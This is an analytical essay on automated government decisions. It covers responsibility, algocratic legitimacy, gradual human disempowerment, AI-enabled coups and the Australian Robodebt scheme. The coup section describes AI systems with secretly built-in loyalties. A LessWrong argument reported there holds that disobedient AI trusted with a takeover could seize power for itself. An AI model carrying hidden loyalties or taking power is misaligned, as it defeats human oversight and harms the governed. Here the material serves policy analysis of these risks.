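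Trufanova argues that AI cannot be responsible for decisions because only a subject, someone who acts on their own reasoning and free will, can be responsible, and AI is not a subject. If people treat it as one, she expects a literal technocracy, in which technical systems make the decisions and a mistake is a malfunction for which nobody answers. In an example she takes from the philosopher Tatiana Leshkevich, a bank refuses a loan because of its model's output, and the applicant can blame no one. In matters of life, freedom and well-being, Trufanova would give AI only an advisory role. An expert should make the decision with the machine's help, rather than routinely approve a decision the machine has made. Developers, experts and the officials who act on the advice would all remain responsible.

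Her main example is a patient with sepsis. An AI assistant calculates that amputating the whole leg offers a 90% chance of saving the patient, while amputating only the toes has worse odds and might lead to a second operation. A surgeon may still choose to amputate only the toes, because surgeons understand what it would mean not to walk. Part of the problem is that the machine has the wrong target. A system that accounted for how much the patient valued walking might also recommend amputating only the toes. Either way, the choice ought to be the patient's.

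Trufanova gives another reason for keeping human judgment, which would hold even if AI systems had better targets. People can fear doing harm and feel remorse afterwards, whereas an AI system doesn't care whether it is wrong or whether anyone punishes it. This is doubtful as a claim about the quality of decisions, since some officials don't care either, and exhausted doctors who care a lot still make mistakes. It is more convincing as an account of what an injured person is owed, which may include an answer from someone who understands the harm they did.

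Slavin, an economist who is also at the Financial University, is more open to the idea that a machine could bear responsibility. He thinks that a future AI as mentally capable as humans might become a new kind of participant in society, partly by understanding that its existence is finite, and that people would then have to redefine responsibility. No ministry has such an AI today, so his idea doesn't allow officials to shift blame to the systems they use now.

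### What the law can assign

A legislature can close much of the gap by deciding who is liable. *Socio-philosophical analysis of the prospects and potential risks* (Bodrov and Borisova, 2023), an article about intelligent management systems, reviews Russian legal scholars who take this approach. Natalia Apostolova wants the programmer, manufacturer or user to be liable, depending on what each did or failed to do. Pavel Biryukov finds nothing in national or international law that would let an autonomous system bear liability, and there is no need under European Union law to make it a legal person. The European Parliament once suggested giving such systems the status of "electronic person". A. D. Pomeranets considers that extremely dangerous because it would reduce the responsibility of the people who program and control the systems, and courts would have no suitable punishment for a machine.

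These proposals have an advantage over the philosophical ones because they don't require anyone to decide who was morally at fault. A statute could oblige the agency to compensate every claimant it wrongly refuses. The woman would then get her money, but only if she found out about the mistake, and perhaps only after losing her flat. Compensating her also wouldn't require anyone to explain why the agency refused her claim. And if the law made the clerk liable without giving the clerk power to overrule the system, the clerk would be a scapegoat.

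The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger helps explain why she might remain dissatisfied. A possible loss is a risk when people attribute it to a decision, and a danger when they attribute it to something external. The same loss can therefore be a risk for the person who makes the decision and a danger for someone else affected by it. Suppose a minister accepts that one refusal in a hundred will be wrong. The minister takes a risk, having compared the errors with the savings, and can change the policy if the comparison turns out badly. The woman faces a danger, since she had no say in the error rate and may never learn what it is. Proof that clerks used to make two mistakes in a hundred gives the minister a good reason to choose the system, but it is a less complete answer to her.

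Luhmann's distinction applies equally to decisions made by clerks, whose mistakes also affect claimants who didn't choose them. But automation can put the decision further out of a claimant's reach by replacing an official she can meet with a threshold that someone has set for the whole country.

### Danaher's argument from legitimacy

Someone could receive the right decision from an agency that accepts full liability and still object that she had no part in it and couldn't understand it. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* develops this objection into an argument about legitimacy, which public decision-making needs to have rightful authority over people. By "algocracy" he means government in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people take part in decisions. He intends the word to be neutral and isn't describing computers that seize power. He builds on the sociologist A. Aneesh,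 who contrasted algocracy with markets, where prices guide what people do, and bureaucracies, where laws and regulations do. The three often overlap.

Danaher separates two concerns that people tend to confuse. The hiddenness concern is that agencies collect and use personal data secretly and without consent. The opacity concern is that the basis of a decision may be beyond human understanding. Privacy law can help with hiddenness, but someone who has consented to every use of her data may still be unable to follow how a model reached its result.

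His argument adapts one by the political philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund showed that people who judge government only by its results may have to accept such rule. Danaher widens the idea, following Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. The better decision-makers don't have to be wiser in general or hold power permanently. It is enough that they do better on a limited set of decisions, and an algorithm might do that. With algorithms in place of experts, the argument can be set out as follows:

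1. There are results, independent of the procedure, by which people should judge the legitimacy of public decisions, such as less crime or better welfare.
2. For some decisions, algorithms are better than people at achieving those results.
3. Where that is so, giving algorithms sole or main authority makes the procedure more likely to be legitimate, as far as results go.
4. There is therefore a reason of legitimacy to hand those decisions over.
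5. But legitimacy also depends on whether people can understand public decisions and take part in making them.
6. Reliance on algorithms, especially those nobody can interpret, reduces both.
7. Handing decisions over may therefore damage legitimacy even where it improves results.

The second step is a factual claim that has to be established task by task. The bail simulations support it for one narrow prediction, but the model does not cover the value judgments behind a bail decision. Danaher defends the fifth step by arguing that both results and procedure matter, because he finds the implications of counting only one unacceptable. If only results mattered, a court might be justified in treating witnesses cruelly to get more accurate evidence, while a respectful hearing might justify a decision with plainly bad consequences if only procedure did.

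That mixed view makes the conclusion less absolute, because a gain in one kind of legitimacy can offset a loss in the other. A large improvement in results might justify a small loss of understanding. Whether the sixth step holds also depends on the system. Claimants can use a published points table to see where they lost points, even if they had no part in writing it. If a model is too complex to interpret, a supervising official may understand its decision no better than the claimant does.

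Danaher considers two responses. The first is resistance, or keeping such systems out of public decisions. He thinks this is morally undesirable because the systems can bring real benefits. In the bail case, if the estimates of Kleinberg and colleagues are right, not using the model would mean more crime or more people in jail than necessary. The second response is accommodation, or using the systems while preserving meaningful human participation and understanding. He thinks this is hard to achieve, and concludes that neither response is likely to succeed without endangering other things people value about public decision-making. His pessimism is most justified where only an uninterpretable model gives good results. If a simple model does nearly as well, an agency can preserve human participation and understanding with little loss in performance.

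Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opaque government is illegitimate because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of government's obligations to the public, not because opacity is itself the problem. Algorithms do not seem to be bound by such obligations in the relevant sense. Standards of legitimacy developed for human rulers therefore apply to them with less force, and critics of algocracy, or rule by algorithms, need a new argument. This is a serious difficulty for objections to algocracy as such. It is less of a difficulty for objections to how a ministry uses an algorithm today, because the ministry still has obligations to claimants. If the law requires reasons for a refusal, that requirement still applies when the ministry uses software.

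Human bureaucracies are opaque too. The asylum seekers in Miami could not have known how much depended on which judge got their case, and a judge's written reasons may not be the real cause of the ruling. In some respects, outsiders can examine a computer system more thoroughly, because they can run the same claim through it a thousand times and change one fact each time, which nobody can do with a judge. Any argument that assumes officials are transparent therefore fails.

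Officials should still have to give reasons, because a stated reason is useful even if it describes the official's thinking imperfectly. The woman can dispute it, and an appeal body can use it to ask why the official refused her but accepted a neighbour in the same position. An automated system could meet that standard if the agency gave a reason for each refusal, checked that the system had followed it, and reversed the decision when the reason proved false. The comparison with officials therefore favors a properly examined system over an unexamined clerk, but it doesn't justify replacing one unexplained decision with another.

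### Efficiency and humane values

Bodrov and Borisova conclude that management cannot be completely transferred to artificial systems. They equate objective management with management that achieves a social system's goals, and observe that whoever carries out an objective decision adds something subjective to it. That may be true of a manager who receives a recommendation, but it doesn't apply to a benefit payment that a computer both approves and sends. Their stronger point comes from John Searle, who argued that a program can produce the right answers without understanding them. Such a machine couldn't appreciate the significance of what it does. This is a reason not to hand over certain decisions, but it doesn't show that handing them over is impossible.

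Slavin accepts that governments will use AI and asks how they can do so without giving up humane values. He wants control to combine expertise with the experience of ordinary users, because most people lack the technical knowledge to say what restrictions an advanced model needs, and experts have no special authority to decide how much other people should value its uses. He draws on the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who proposed layers of control: reliable engineering, management that prioritizes safety, independent certification, and government regulation. Slavin also holds that even perfect regulation couldn't replace ethical norms, and that trust between state and citizens becomes critical once AI gives the state unprecedented means of control.

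Dividing the work between experts and the public is sensible. In the rent case, experts could measure how often the system wrongly accuses people of fraud, and claimants and voters could help decide how many false accusations are too many. Slavin doesn't explain how to settle disagreements between the two groups, or what happens when a government ignores both.

His discussion of China's social credit system shows what his approach can miss. He describes a system that rates citizens by their personal, financial and political behavior and can restrict their access to travel, schools and benefits, though it was not fully in place in every province. In his view, whether the system is good or bad depends on whether the authorities also use the data to help people. On Danaher's account, even a score that brings someone benefits can be illegitimate if that person can't find out how officials calculated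 it or help decide what it should measure.

### Judgment that people stop using

*AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 Scientific American essay by a member of the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, argues that the real existential threat is the loss of human judgment. It calls the danger existential in a philosophical sense because people are creatures who make judgments, for example about whom to hire or who should get a loan. The more of these judgments they leave to algorithms, the worse they become at making them. The essay predicts that humanity will survive, but with a poorer way of life.

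The essay offers no measurements of this decline. It also dismisses catastrophic risks partly because AI in 2023 carried out specific tasks and couldn't plan, which no longer describes AI agents well. But the loss of judgment doesn't depend on AI being limited in that way, and Vinnik suggests how it might happen in an office. Expert knowledge is based on classification, so if geologists let a machine identify every rock, they may forget the criteria for telling rocks apart, and eventually the concepts behind the criteria. Benefits staff could similarly lose the ability to say what counts as income or a household. Vinnik estimates, without data on any workforce, that this takes anywhere from five or six years (the length of a university education) to thirty (a generation).

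AI may also change the work itself. Trufanova quotes the philosopher Natalia Yastreb, who argues that social systems adapt to AI until a tool meant to help with a task begins to alter the task. For instance, a benefits office might stop asking for evidence that its software can't process. New clerks would then never learn that their predecessors had used such evidence to decide cases.

People can often prevent or reverse such losses. Vinnik notes that navigators still learn to work without electronic systems and that artillery crews still train with printed tables and arithmetic. A benefits office could likewise have its staff decide some claims by hand. In public administration, Vinnik fears blurred responsibility, lost skills and discouraged citizens. He regards the threat of a machine spontaneously acquiring a will of its own as wholly fictitious at the current stage of technology.

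The arguments for human judgment show that automation can wrong people and make government less legitimate even when it makes fewer mistakes. They do not yet establish an existential risk in Bostrom and Ord's sense, because none shows that the damage would be permanent. Even if a state refused claims for decades without giving reasons, and nobody was answerable, a later government could still change the law, compensate the victims and train new clerks.

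## The case that people could permanently lose control of their institutions

A later government can repair that kind of damage only if voters can still elect it and it has people able to do the work. Some writers think automation could eventually remove both conditions. Most describe a slow loss that nobody intends, while others describe a small group using AI to seize power.

### Six claims about a gradual loss

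Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the word "alignment" to whole institutions as well as to AI systems. An economy, a culture or a state is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though imperfectly, and nothing guarantees that this will continue.
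2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
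5. Economies, cultures and states affect one another, so a loss of influence over one can lead to a loss of influence over the others.
6. If all of them drift, people may become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends largely on the difference between explicit and implicit influence. The woman who applied for help with her rent uses explicit influence when she appeals against a refusal or votes against the minister responsible. She has implicit influence even if she does neither. The government gains if she keeps her home and finds work, because it can then tax her wages. An office without automation also needs a clerk to refuse her claim, and the clerk may object to a cruel rule.

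Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because nobody has lived in a society without it. For the same reason, nobody can measure how much it matters. A government that treats its citizens decently might do so because it needs them, or because of laws and convictions that would remain if it didn't.

This could happen without a hostile machine or a sudden advance in AI. Every AI agent in a ministry could do exactly what officials ask while the ministry as a whole became less responsive to the public. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would therefore give people more time to respond, but it wouldn't refute the argument.

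### What governments need from citizens

Most governments get a large part of their money by taxing what people earn and spend, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and in work. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for resources. They think the need to invest in education and the rule of law also helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations.

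Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood that shows how far taxes on work could fall. Let α be the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and let ε measure how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. The most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP, is:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

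If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is about 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, 18% when it receives 80%, and 5% when it receives 95%. A government could replace the lost revenue by taxing AI companies, but it would then depend on their profits instead of its citizens' work.

Governments also need people to carry out orders. Suppose a minister wants to stop rent support in districts that voted for the opposition. If clerks decide the claims, the minister must instruct thousands of them, and some will delay or tell a journalist. An automated system could apply the rule to every file overnight. Kulveit and colleagues expect rulers to find this attractive, because AI systems they control wouldn't take bribes, build their own following or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Supporters of automation value the same consistency when it stops a harsh judge from ignoring the rules.

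Police officers and soldiers restrain a government in a similar way. A ruler can't mistreat the population too badly if the army recruits from it, and individual units can refuse an order. In August 1991 an attempted coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite KGB troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Autonomous weapons would remove the possibility of refusal unless their designers built in some equivalent. AI surveillance could also help the police predict a protest and break it up before it grows.

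Finally, governments rely on willing compliance. Most people pay their taxes and obey the law without an officer supervising them, and a state that had to force everyone would not have enough officers. Automation could greatly reduce the number of officers needed to monitor people and force them to comply.

A benefits algorithm removes the clerk who might refuse an order, but the government still needs taxpayers and soldiers. The argument becomes much stronger if AI also replaces most workers in the economy and most people in the security forces, which is a far larger change than automating public administration.

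Governments also look after some people they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet elected governments often treat them generously, largely because they vote. Explicit influence such as voting can evidently protect a group that contributes little to the economy. It is less clear whether it would protect a whole population that contributed little, because pensioners live among workers whose cooperation the government still needs and who expect to grow old themselves.

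### What oil states show

Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to a rentier state, which lives largely on outside income such as oil revenue. Rulers of a rentier state don't have to tax their citizens much, so citizens have less reason to take part in politics, and the rulers can use the outside income to keep the elite and the army loyal. Oil also brings in a lot of money with few workers, as AI might.

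The comparison works less well as a prediction of poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman show that people can live fairly comfortably with little say in how they are governed. Their governments have spent oil money on public jobs, health care and subsidies. Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to group them with states such as Venezuela, where they write that most people live in abject poverty because the government has no incentive to look after them.

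Kulveit and colleagues call such a condition relative disempowerment when AI causes it. Crime might fall and public services might improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI advice about which laws to pass and how to write them, and protests would have little effect. Under absolute disempowerment, people couldn't secure basic freedoms or even necessities. The state might treat them as a threat and govern them with laws too complicated for them to understand, and AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy.

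Absolute disempowerment would clearly be existential if it were worldwide and permanent. Relative disempowerment is harder to classify, since people might live better than they do now. Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss of potential, because humanity could no longer use its resources for ends it chose. This loss fits Ord's definition of existential risk only if people could never regain that ability.

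Norway is a reason for optimism, because it was a democracy before it began producing oil and has remained one. Political scientists still argue over whether oil entrenches autocrats or whether countries with weak institutions handle oil wealth badly. Today's democracies would already have courts, parties and newspapers when AI revenue arrived, so Norway may be a better guide to them than Saudi Arabia. The United Arab Emirates has ambitious plans for AI agents, but its experience can't show whether the argument is right. It is an oil state with no personal income tax, so it never depended on its citizens in the way the argument describes.

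AI differs from oil in two other ways. Rulers of oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries, whereas AI might replace these people too, so the comparison understates the risk. An oil field also can't move, but Irwin and colleagues point out that AI companies can shift their profits to low-tax countries. A government funded by those profits might no longer depend on its citizens, but it would depend on a few firms that could threaten to leave.

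### How one loss leads to another

People might hope to use one institution to correct another, for instance by having the state support workers whom AI has replaced. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this can shift the problem instead of solving it. Suppose AI does most paid work and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. The woman in the rent case would depend on the government for everything she buys, while the government would no longer need taxes from her work. Whoever controlled the payment system could threaten to cut her off.

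People now influence the economy as both workers and consumers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour receives about 60%. People who lose their wages also lose much of their influence as consumers, unless another source of income replaces those wages. Companies that profit from replacing workers can then spend part of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, to secure rules that let them replace more.

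Culture can add to the problem. An ideology that ruined its followers used to run out of people to spread it, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, translate and recommend material could keep it spreading with far fewer human followers. A government could respond by regulating what these systems write and recommend, but that would give it more power over what citizens believe, including about the government itself.

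Kulveit and colleagues think competition will cause people to lose control of their institutions, because institutions that keep people in charge will lose to those that don't. This is plausible for companies and armies, but much less so for a rent-support office, since no country loses a war or a market because clerks decide rent-support claims. Even under real pressure to save money, a parliament can decide to pay for slower decisions.

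### Five harms and a blackout

In the accumulative scenario, institutions break down, whereas in the earlier scenarios they keep working while people lose influence over them. In Kasirzadeh's thought experiment, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs by 2040. Governments have failed to pay an adequate basic income, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake recordings and tailored propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household devices and use them together to attack power grids and communication networks. Surveillance is so extensive that many people censor themselves.

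Each of these harms would take away something a society needs in an emergency. People who can't tell a real announcement from a fake one may ignore instructions that would save them. Families without savings can't wait long for shops to reopen. Citizens who distrust the government are less likely to cooperate with it, and those who fear being watched are less likely to report problems. A society might withstand any one of these weaknesses, but together they leave it with few ways to recover.

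Then someone uses AI to attack power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that manipulation had already made unstable, and riots follow. AI faults that had seemed minor spread into health care and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Public administration plays only a secondary role in this account. It supplies some of the surveillance and fragile infrastructure, but much of the damage comes from crime, propaganda and unemployment.

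Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but trade and travel recovered, so it does little to show that disruption lasts. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a non-existential catastrophe. The scenario supports this version better, since nothing in it explains why the survivors could never rebuild.

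### Deliberation as an expense

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) offers one explanation for why officials who saw such dangers coming might still fail to stop. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of mental work.) Once an institution counts the time its staff spend deliberating as a cost, reducing that time looks like good management. This explanation applies to any office with a performance target.

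Suppose a clerk takes forty minutes to assess a rent claim and an AI system takes two seconds. A manager who has to cut waiting times gives the system the routine claims. The clerks then get less practice and become worse at judging difficult claims, so the manager has a stronger reason to hand those over too. The UAE's speed targets give its managers this kind of incentive.

Sahoo adds two other pressures. AI systems that choose which information gets attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow dangers, so governments move their experts from prevention to emergencies. A system's targets also reflect what people valued when someone set them. If public values change after officials have lost the ability to revise the targets, the system will keep enforcing the old targets.

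A simple equation represents the loss of ability. *C* is an institution's capacity to challenge and change what its AI systems recommend, and *D* is the share of decisions made without human deliberation. The term *u* equals 1 if the capacity goes unused and 0 if people use it:

*C* next year = *C* this year × (1 − δ*D* − α*u*)

Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α, which here stands for the effect of disuse, at 0.09. An office that delegates everything therefore loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year. It loses about half its capacity in four years and has about 6% left after fifteen. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years, or 8 to 50 years with other rates.

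But the equation never lets capacity rise. If an office stops delegating altogether, *C* stays where it is. The model therefore assumes that the loss is irreversible, so it can't be evidence that it is. Suppose instead that the office began with a capacity of 100 and training restored 5 points a year. Even with complete delegation, capacity would level off at about 29, and it would climb again once the clerks went back to deciding claims.

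Sahoo's verbal argument is more useful than the equation. Rebuilding expertise would cost money that an institution could spend on AI systems with better short-term results, so a manager under pressure wouldn't rebuild it. That could well happen in one agency, but the loss would be permanent only if nobody with authority over the budget ever chose to rebuild.

The historical evidence adds little to this case. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and describes this as a drop from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those percentages can't be right, because the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. Even correct percentages would show that human politicians neglected prevention, not that people lost control to AI.

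### Ruling without officials or soldiers

The losses described so far could happen without anyone planning them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers people who would take power on purpose. According to its summary, even dictators today need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. Those people can refuse, but if AI did their jobs, a small group or even one person might rule without them.

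Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could enable a coup. AI systems that replace officials or soldiers might be loyal only to the head of the institution, whereas the people they replaced also felt bound by the law or their conscience. Someone might build a secret loyalty into a system while developing it, so that a ministry could buy and use it without knowing whom it served. And a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems, leaving everyone else unable to match their planning or cyberattacks. Davidson and colleagues consider heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects the most likely to attempt a coup, and they think it could happen even in an established democracy.

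Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, distinguishes three routes to power. Plotters could take over the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own force of AI-controlled weapons, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. The last route is the closest to automated social management. A president whose agencies ran on obedient AI agents could order tax audits of opponents, hold up a newspaper's permits and stop payments to hostile cities. Each order might look like routine administration, and no official would be able to refuse or expose it.

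A ruler of this kind would still need people to run the data centres, supply the chips and repair the weapons, and any of them might refuse. But there would be far fewer of them than in an army or a civil service, so they would be easier to reward or watch. The report also focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyberattacks, and software that only scores rent claims wouldn't give a plotter those abilities.

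In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that using AI to take over a country would make it very easy for disobedient AI to take power for itself. The plotter would have to trust the AI with the takeover, and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. If the AI handed over power as instructed, that would be some evidence that people can make AI obey. But the argument seems right, and it suggests that a plotter who got rid of disloyal people would also get rid of anyone able to stop the AI if it disobeyed.

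A coup in one country wouldn't by itself be an existential catastrophe, because dictators die, quarrel with their successors and lose wars. An automated army might prevent the mutinies that have ended many regimes, but to last forever the regime would also have to survive every succession and outlast or dominate every rival state.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the gradual scenarios are unlikely because they leave out what people would do about them. He says the scenarios from Kasirzadeh and from Kulveit and colleagues include only positive feedback, in which each loss makes the next more likely. Societies also have negative feedback, which counteracts change, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a room that gets too warm. Because the forecasts omit this, he says, they amount to technological determinism,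 the view that technology follows its own logic and largely dictates how society changes.

People act on their beliefs about a technology, and this can change events. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. A forecast about AI can instead prevent what it predicts. If people believe they are about to lose control, they may vote, strike or legislate in ways that prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that is caused by the expectation of very advanced AI and could redirect or stop the technology before it arrives.

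Jedlička can draw on many historical examples of resistance. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike, partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička notes that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people who have lost their jobs or their autonomy.

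He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls both companies and public debate. A technology that spreads at different speeds under different laws may produce very different results in each country, rather than the "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If one country went badly wrong, others could see what had happened and change course.

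Jedlička goes a little too far in charging that the scenarios contain only positive feedback. Kasirzadeh includes riots, citizens who resist surveillance and partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, and consider countries that hold back from using AI. But Jedlička is right in a narrower sense, because resistance in Kasirzadeh's scenario mostly leads to more surveillance or more disorder, and neither paper explains under what conditions it would succeed.

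Kulveit and colleagues wrote before him, but their paper contains an answer, which is that automation weakens the means of resistance. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers. A tax revolt hurts a government that depends on taxes, and a crowd can win if soldiers won't fire on it. People lose all of these forms of pressure once neither the economy nor the state needs them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to make countries more alike. If some states give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those where citizens have the least influence.

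The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. The writers won limits on the use of AI because the studios still needed scripts. The Luddites faced a government that had plenty of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Both cases show that people resist and that they do better when the other side depends on them, but no historical case shows what happens once a government depends on hardly anyone.

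Jedlička's account supports both sides in places. He describes how early choices become hard to reverse, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 fixed the width of railway track. Ministries that build all their services on one AI platform might find that platform just as hard to replace. He also accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt. Conflict could help someone attempting a coup, because unrest gives a government a reason to automate its police.

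Given his objection, a smooth, unopposed loss of control is much less likely, especially early on, when people still have jobs, votes and a place in the army. But the objection doesn't show that people would use this influence before it shrank.

### What would make the loss permanent

The claim that this risk is existential depends on the loss of control being irreversible, and the sources offer the least evidence for this step. Sahoo assumes irreversibility in an equation, Kasirzadeh presents it as the outcome of a thought experiment, and Kulveit and colleagues infer it from people losing the means to resist.

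*Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) gives another reason to expect a permanent loss of control. Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues that autonomous AI is moving beyond the reach of law, because a fine or a prison sentence can influence a person or a company but not an algorithm. Withdrawing AI also becomes harder as governments build it into their basic functions, and he considers authoritarian states just as vulnerable as democracies. His argument is strongest for agents that run on decentralised networks, where there may be no operator for a court to punish. It is weak for a benefits system, because a court can order the ministry to switch the system off, although the ministry can obey only if it still has another way to pay people.

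For the loss to be permanent, several kinds of repair would have to fail, and keep failing in enough of the world to determine humanity's future:

- **Correction of errors.** People would have to lose the ability to discover wrongful decisions, reverse them and change the system that made them. This could happen even if the right of appeal survived on paper. Sahoo imagines a complaints process in which other AI systems do the auditing and hardly any complaint succeeds.
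- **Containment of failures.** A breakdown would have to spread faster than engineers and officials could isolate it, and destroy what they needed to rebuild. Kasirzadeh's scenario requires this. Gradual disempowerment doesn't, because its institutions can go on working smoothly.
- **Human review.** Officials with the authority to overrule a system would have to stop using it, lose the knowledge to use it well, or give way to machines that obey a few rulers.

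These three probably wouldn't fail independently, because the same experienced clerk may recognize wrongful refusals, review the system's decisions and be able to pay claims by hand during a breakdown. A ministry that dismisses her weakens all three at once. If each had a one-in-ten chance of failing for good, all three would fail together once in a thousand cases if the failures were independent, but dependence could raise that chance to as much as one in ten.

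## Whether wrongful automated decisions are found and corrected

The case for automation allows for mistakes, provided they stay within one programme, where someone will notice and correct them. Government programmes in Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and Arkansas test this assumption, and official records show how long correction took. Simple arithmetic gives the number of people a fault harms before it is corrected.

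### How errors add up

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, 1% of them are wrong, and nobody discovers the fault for 180 days. The number of wrong decisions is then:

10,000 × 0.01 × 180 = 18,000

A clerk who decides 20 claims a day, and is wrong twice as often, makes 72 mistakes in the same period.

This comparison makes the machine look slightly worse than it is. An agency would need 500 such clerks to decide 10,000 claims a day, and even at an error rate of 1% they would make 18,000 mistakes. But different clerks make different mistakes, so a claimant wrongly refused by one may be approved by another. A faulty rule gives the same wrong answer to everyone in the same position, however often they apply, but once someone finds the fault, a programmer can correct it for everyone at once.

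Most safeguards reduce one of the three numbers:

| Safeguard | What changes | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 18,000 |
| Start with a tenth of the claims | 1,000 decisions a day | 1,800 |
| Test on old files and remove half the errors before launch | 0.5% wrong | 9,000 |
| Recheck 100 random decisions every day | Discovery after 7 days | 700 |

Random checks can find wrongful decisions quickly, even when errors are rare. If 1% of decisions are wrong, checkers who review 100 random files a day have a 63% chance of seeing at least one wrong decision on the first day and a 99.9% chance within a week. To recognize the error, however, they have to look beyond the system's own records. If an incorrect payroll report caused a refusal, checkers who compare the refusal only with that report will approve it.

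A successful appeal corrects one of the 18,000 decisions, but it changes none of the three numbers unless the agency asks why the decision was wrong. The calculation also assumes that the agency stops using a faulty rule as soon as someone discovers the fault. In Australia, government lawyers pointed out the fault before the system existed, but the system still ran for four years.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the nickname of an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It used simple averaging, not machine learning. Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earn each fortnight, but the tax office had only totals from employers, often for a whole year. The system divided the total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had declared. If the average was higher and the person didn't explain why, the system could treat the difference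 as undeclared income and demand money back.

For example, a student might earn A$26,000 between July and December, then claim benefits for six months while earning nothing, and declare all of this correctly. Averaging her income assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she appears to owe money for benefits she was entitled to.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later investigated the scheme. Its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how much automation had changed. Officers used to treat a mismatch with tax data as a reason to look at a file. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for details if necessary. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, and recipients had to prove that they owed nothing. Some needed payslips from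 five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services gave the government its first warning in late 2014, advising that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015 a briefing told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards didn't mention averaging and said no new law was necessary.

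By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, and the press had spent weeks reporting on debts that were plainly wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, began an inquiry. The department gave him new legal advice that supported averaging. When he asked for the 2014 advice, officials falsely told him that the scheme had changed since then. In April he reported that the system raised accurate debts from the information available. For the next two years, ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

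According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), one official intentionally misled another department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and a second intentionally misled the ombudsman. The commission cleared four other people of corruption. It didn't refer the two officials for prosecution, because a criminal court couldn't hear some of their key admissions.

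Appeals didn't stop the scheme either. Members of a tribunal cancelled some debts because averaging couldn't prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. Because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, few other people could learn from them. In August 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, but the department left the advice in draft.

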